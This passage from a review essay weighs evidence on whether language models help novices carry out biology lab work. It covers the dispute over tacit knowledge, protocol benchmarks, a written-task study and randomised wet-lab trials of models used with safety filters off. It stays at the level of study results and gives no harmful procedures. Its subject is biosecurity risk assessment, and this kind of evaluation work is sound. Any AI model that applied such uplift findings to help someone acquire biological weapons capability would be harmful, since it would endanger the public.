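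Their historical example is a Norwegian extremist with no scientific training who learned complex chemistry from online sources, largely by troubleshooting problems as they arose. They also asked three 2024 language models about a virology procedure and judged the guidance accurate. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reach a similar conclusion from their own laboratory experience. They argue that inexperience is a weak safeguard because the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills.

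The extremist had no language model, so the case shows that a determined beginner can sometimes get past the barrier, but not that models lower it. It also doesn't show how many others tried and gave up. The dialogues with models have a different weakness. A model can describe an established procedure accurately without identifying why a particular attempt at it will fail, and beginners constantly need help with such failures. One of the three models, GPT-4o, did poorly on BioLP-bench.

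*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that access to information is only one step toward harm, which also requires someone to make and test something physical. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguishes between kinds of tacit knowledge. "Somatic" knowledge is muscle memory, such as the feel of a pipette, and AI assistants may have little effect on it. They could more easily supply "weak" tacit knowledge, meaning undocumented tweaks that someone could write down, and "communal" knowledge, which is spread across specialists in several fields.

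A PCR can fail because the person running it lacks somatic knowledge, the physical skill of doing the work. Suppose a student follows a correct protocol but leaves a droplet in the pipette tip each time, so the mixture contains too little enzyme. The gel stays blank, and reading the protocol won't reveal why. A model might list poor pipetting among a dozen possible causes, but someone has to watch the student pipette to know. BioLP-bench doesn't test this kind of problem, because its mistakes are always in the written protocol.

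The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both accept that models can supply any knowledge people can put into words. They differ on how much laboratory work depends on knowledge that people can't put into words, which only experiments with people can settle.

### Adapting real protocols

BenchBench-Protocol, from August 2026, is the written test closest to everyday laboratory work. Sivakumar and Singhal compared published protocols with the versions that scientists had used, and turned the differences into 149 tasks from 96 protocols. A model receives the published protocol and a question phrased as a scientist would ask it, and answers in its own words. Graders award points for each consideration that a good answer should cover.

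Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available points, and the other eight models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. These are shares of points, not of tasks solved, so a typical answer from Claude Opus 5 left out or mishandled about two-fifths of what mattered. Even when the graders kept only the best of ten attempts at each task, about a quarter of the points were still missed.

The models did comparatively well at reasoning from experimental results to a conclusion. They did worse where the answer depended on tacit knowledge or on judging which option an expert would consider most likely or best. Sivakumar and Singhal think this may explain weaker results in troubleshooting and adapting protocols. This supports the sceptics only moderately, because the diagnosis comes from an informal reading of the models' failures and the tasks were chosen to be hard. No human experts took the test either,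 so a working scientist might also have missed two-fifths of the points.

No one carried out the models' suggestions either. The evaluation also left out raw results, although a scientist has to interpret blurry images and conflicting readings before asking for advice. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of this skill in November 2026, with 100 routine tasks.

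### Novices answering written questions

A model's score doesn't show what a beginner could do with the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology a range of difficult problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Some participants used only the internet, and others could also use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

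Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score, although the experts worked without models and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The 4.16 figure may overstate the gain in accuracy, because it may be a ratio of odds. The largest gain on any single test was about fourfold, so an average slightly above four is hard to explain otherwise. If it is a ratio of odds, a novice who would have answered 20% of the questions correctly without a model would answer about 51% correctly with one, or two and a half times as many.

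That is still a large gain, but the models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them. The novices sometimes overruled correct answers or failed to ask for what they needed. On a written test, the best strategy may be to copy the model's reply, but that isn't enough in a laboratory, where the person still has to carry out the work.

Ten people without science backgrounds did most of the study's written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between the two conditions, so those results depend heavily on a few individuals. A few participants also found some of the public questions online. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a gain of this size, and the study is good evidence that models available in mid-2025 helped beginners on written and multiple-choice tests.

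### The trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested many of the same models in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters off. Hong and colleagues chose these models partly for their high scores on ProtocolQA and VCT.

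Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received a goal for each task but no protocol, so they had to work out the method, equipment and materials themselves. The five tasks used low-risk materials and covered accurate pipetting, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes, and measuring RNA. Together they served as a proxy for the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

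On the trial's main measure, four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks of cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production, against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The table takes completion rates from the trial team's own summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and ratios from Hong and colleagues. A ratio above 1 favours the group with models.

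| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture comes closest to significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without, a significant difference by the trial's one-sided test. People with models also finished that task about six days sooner on average. But the trial team made several comparisons and did not adjust for their number.

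Hong and colleagues also divided the four later tasks into 22 steps and found the group with language models ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than a lead in 21 separate tests would be, because the steps within a task are not independent. Someone who never starts a task counts as missing at every later step, so a modest early lead can carry through the whole sequence. Under the study's statistical model, which allows for this, the probability that language models helped people progress is between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

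### How much uplift the trial allows

Only nine people finished all three core tasks, so luck could easily have decided which group did better. Two more successes in the group with models would have reversed the order. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, and the actual rates were so low that the trial lost much of its statistical power. If models had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

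After the trial ended, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks. They estimated that access to models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would succeed with the internet alone, the central estimate implies that 28% would succeed with a model, and the ends of the interval imply 15% and 52%.

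The trial can't rule out either no effect (a ratio of 1) or a doubling (a ratio of 2), because both ratios lie inside the interval. Its results do make a tripling unlikely, and the estimated probability of at least some benefit is about 86%. The trial therefore doesn't show that models fail to help in the laboratory.

Small gains on single tasks could add up, but they can't simply be multiplied here because success at the three core tasks was far from independent. Multiplying the internet group's success rates for the three tasks gives about a 1% chance of finishing them all, but 6.6% of the group did. This is partly because nobody could attempt virus production before succeeding at cell culture, and probably partly because the same capable people did well at everything. If the tasks had been independent, a 1.42-fold gain on each would have made completing all three almost 2.9 times as likely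 (1.42³). The pooled analysis estimates a 1.32-fold gain for the full core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The trial gives a clearer estimate of how many novices succeed at all. Four of 77 people succeeded, which implies a true completion rate between about 2% and 13%. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the results. The median prediction was that 27% would succeed with a model and 12% without one. Virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, overestimated novices the most, predicting 40% and 30%.

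### Bad advice as well as clumsy hands

The results by task don't fully support either side of the tacit-knowledge dispute. More than half of the novices with only the internet succeeded at cell culture, even though it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people normally learn from a mentor. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so watching someone else do the work may have replaced some of the mentoring. This favours Brent and McKelvey's view that the barrier is lower than it looks, although the novices seem to have learned the skills more from video than from text.

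The models did not raise the completion rate for DNA assembly, which involves more planning on paper. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right materials, and the models often got these choices wrong. Participants with models submitted their first requests sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate.

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the participants' conversations with the models. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. They also report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. This weakens the trial as evidence for a lasting tacit-knowledge barrier, since better models can fix some of the failures.

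Models with high test scores could still be poor guides, partly because ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench start from a nearly correct protocol, while the novices had to find or write one. A beginner may also order the wrong materials and lose days because of a bad suggestion that a specialist would often spot and follow up with a more precise question.

### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller trial produced a more favourable result. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Five could use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. The work took about three days, and each participant was allowed two attempts.

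Three of the five people with o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, the totals were four and three. With such small groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favour of the o1 group about one time in four for the first attempt and one time in two for the final totals. Experts also helped people in both groups when they got stuck. This probably narrowed the difference, and it means the success rates don't reliably show what novices can do alone.

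The observations are more useful than the counts. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The final set-up with o1 seemed to fix this, but its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that researchers should concentrate on describing how uplift happens rather than on statistical significance. Detailed observation did reveal problems that a completion rate would hide, but judging how much risk a model adds still requires an estimate of the size of the effect, and ten people are too few for that.

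### Newer models and better users

The most obvious objection to both trials is that the models they tested are old. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, and most of the models in the larger trial date from the first half of 2025. Luca Righetti, one of that trial's senior authors, wrote in a post for the evaluation group METR (2026) that four new frontier models appeared while the larger trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, and Righetti proposes repeating such studies about every six months and using benchmarks to assess models released in between.

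The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues strengthens this objection because it identifies a specific weakness that has since shrunk. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* adds an example from skilled work. In a project with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio, GPT-5 proposed changes over several rounds of experiments that made a routine DNA-cloning protocol 79 times more efficient. The project had no comparison group working without the model, so it can't measure uplift, but it shows that a model's written suggestions can improve a physical experiment.

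Better advice may not lead to many more successes among beginners. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only 7% of novices with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. These forecasts are cautious, and the forecasters had just learned that their earlier ones were too high. Parry and colleagues point out that progress on benchmarks has tended to be faster than forecast.

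Another objection is that the participants used the models badly. Two in five people in the larger trial never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of sick cells or a failed gel might have been the quickest way to get a diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues' finding that models often did better alone also supports this objection. However, Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at cell culture. Their estimate is imprecise, and is compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to a large benefit for heavy users. Everyone had received four hours of training, but a determined person with months to practise might learn to get far more out of a model, and neither trial lasted long enough to test this.

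Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Someone with a biology degree and a year at the bench can already pipette and recognise some bad advice, so a model may supply what they lack. Or they may gain less, because they already know most of what the model would tell them. No wet-lab trial comparing experienced people with and without a model seems to have appeared by May 2026. Righetti considers such trials essential but much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define, and recommends starting pilots now.

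Machines are taking over some of the manual work in laboratories. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn written requests into experiments with DNA. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out by itself. If such systems spread, a user's lack of manual skill would matter less, and the ability to notice a mistake in a protocol would matter more. However, people built AutoDNA, prepared its materials and stepped in when equipment failed, and its developers did not measure how much it would help a novice.
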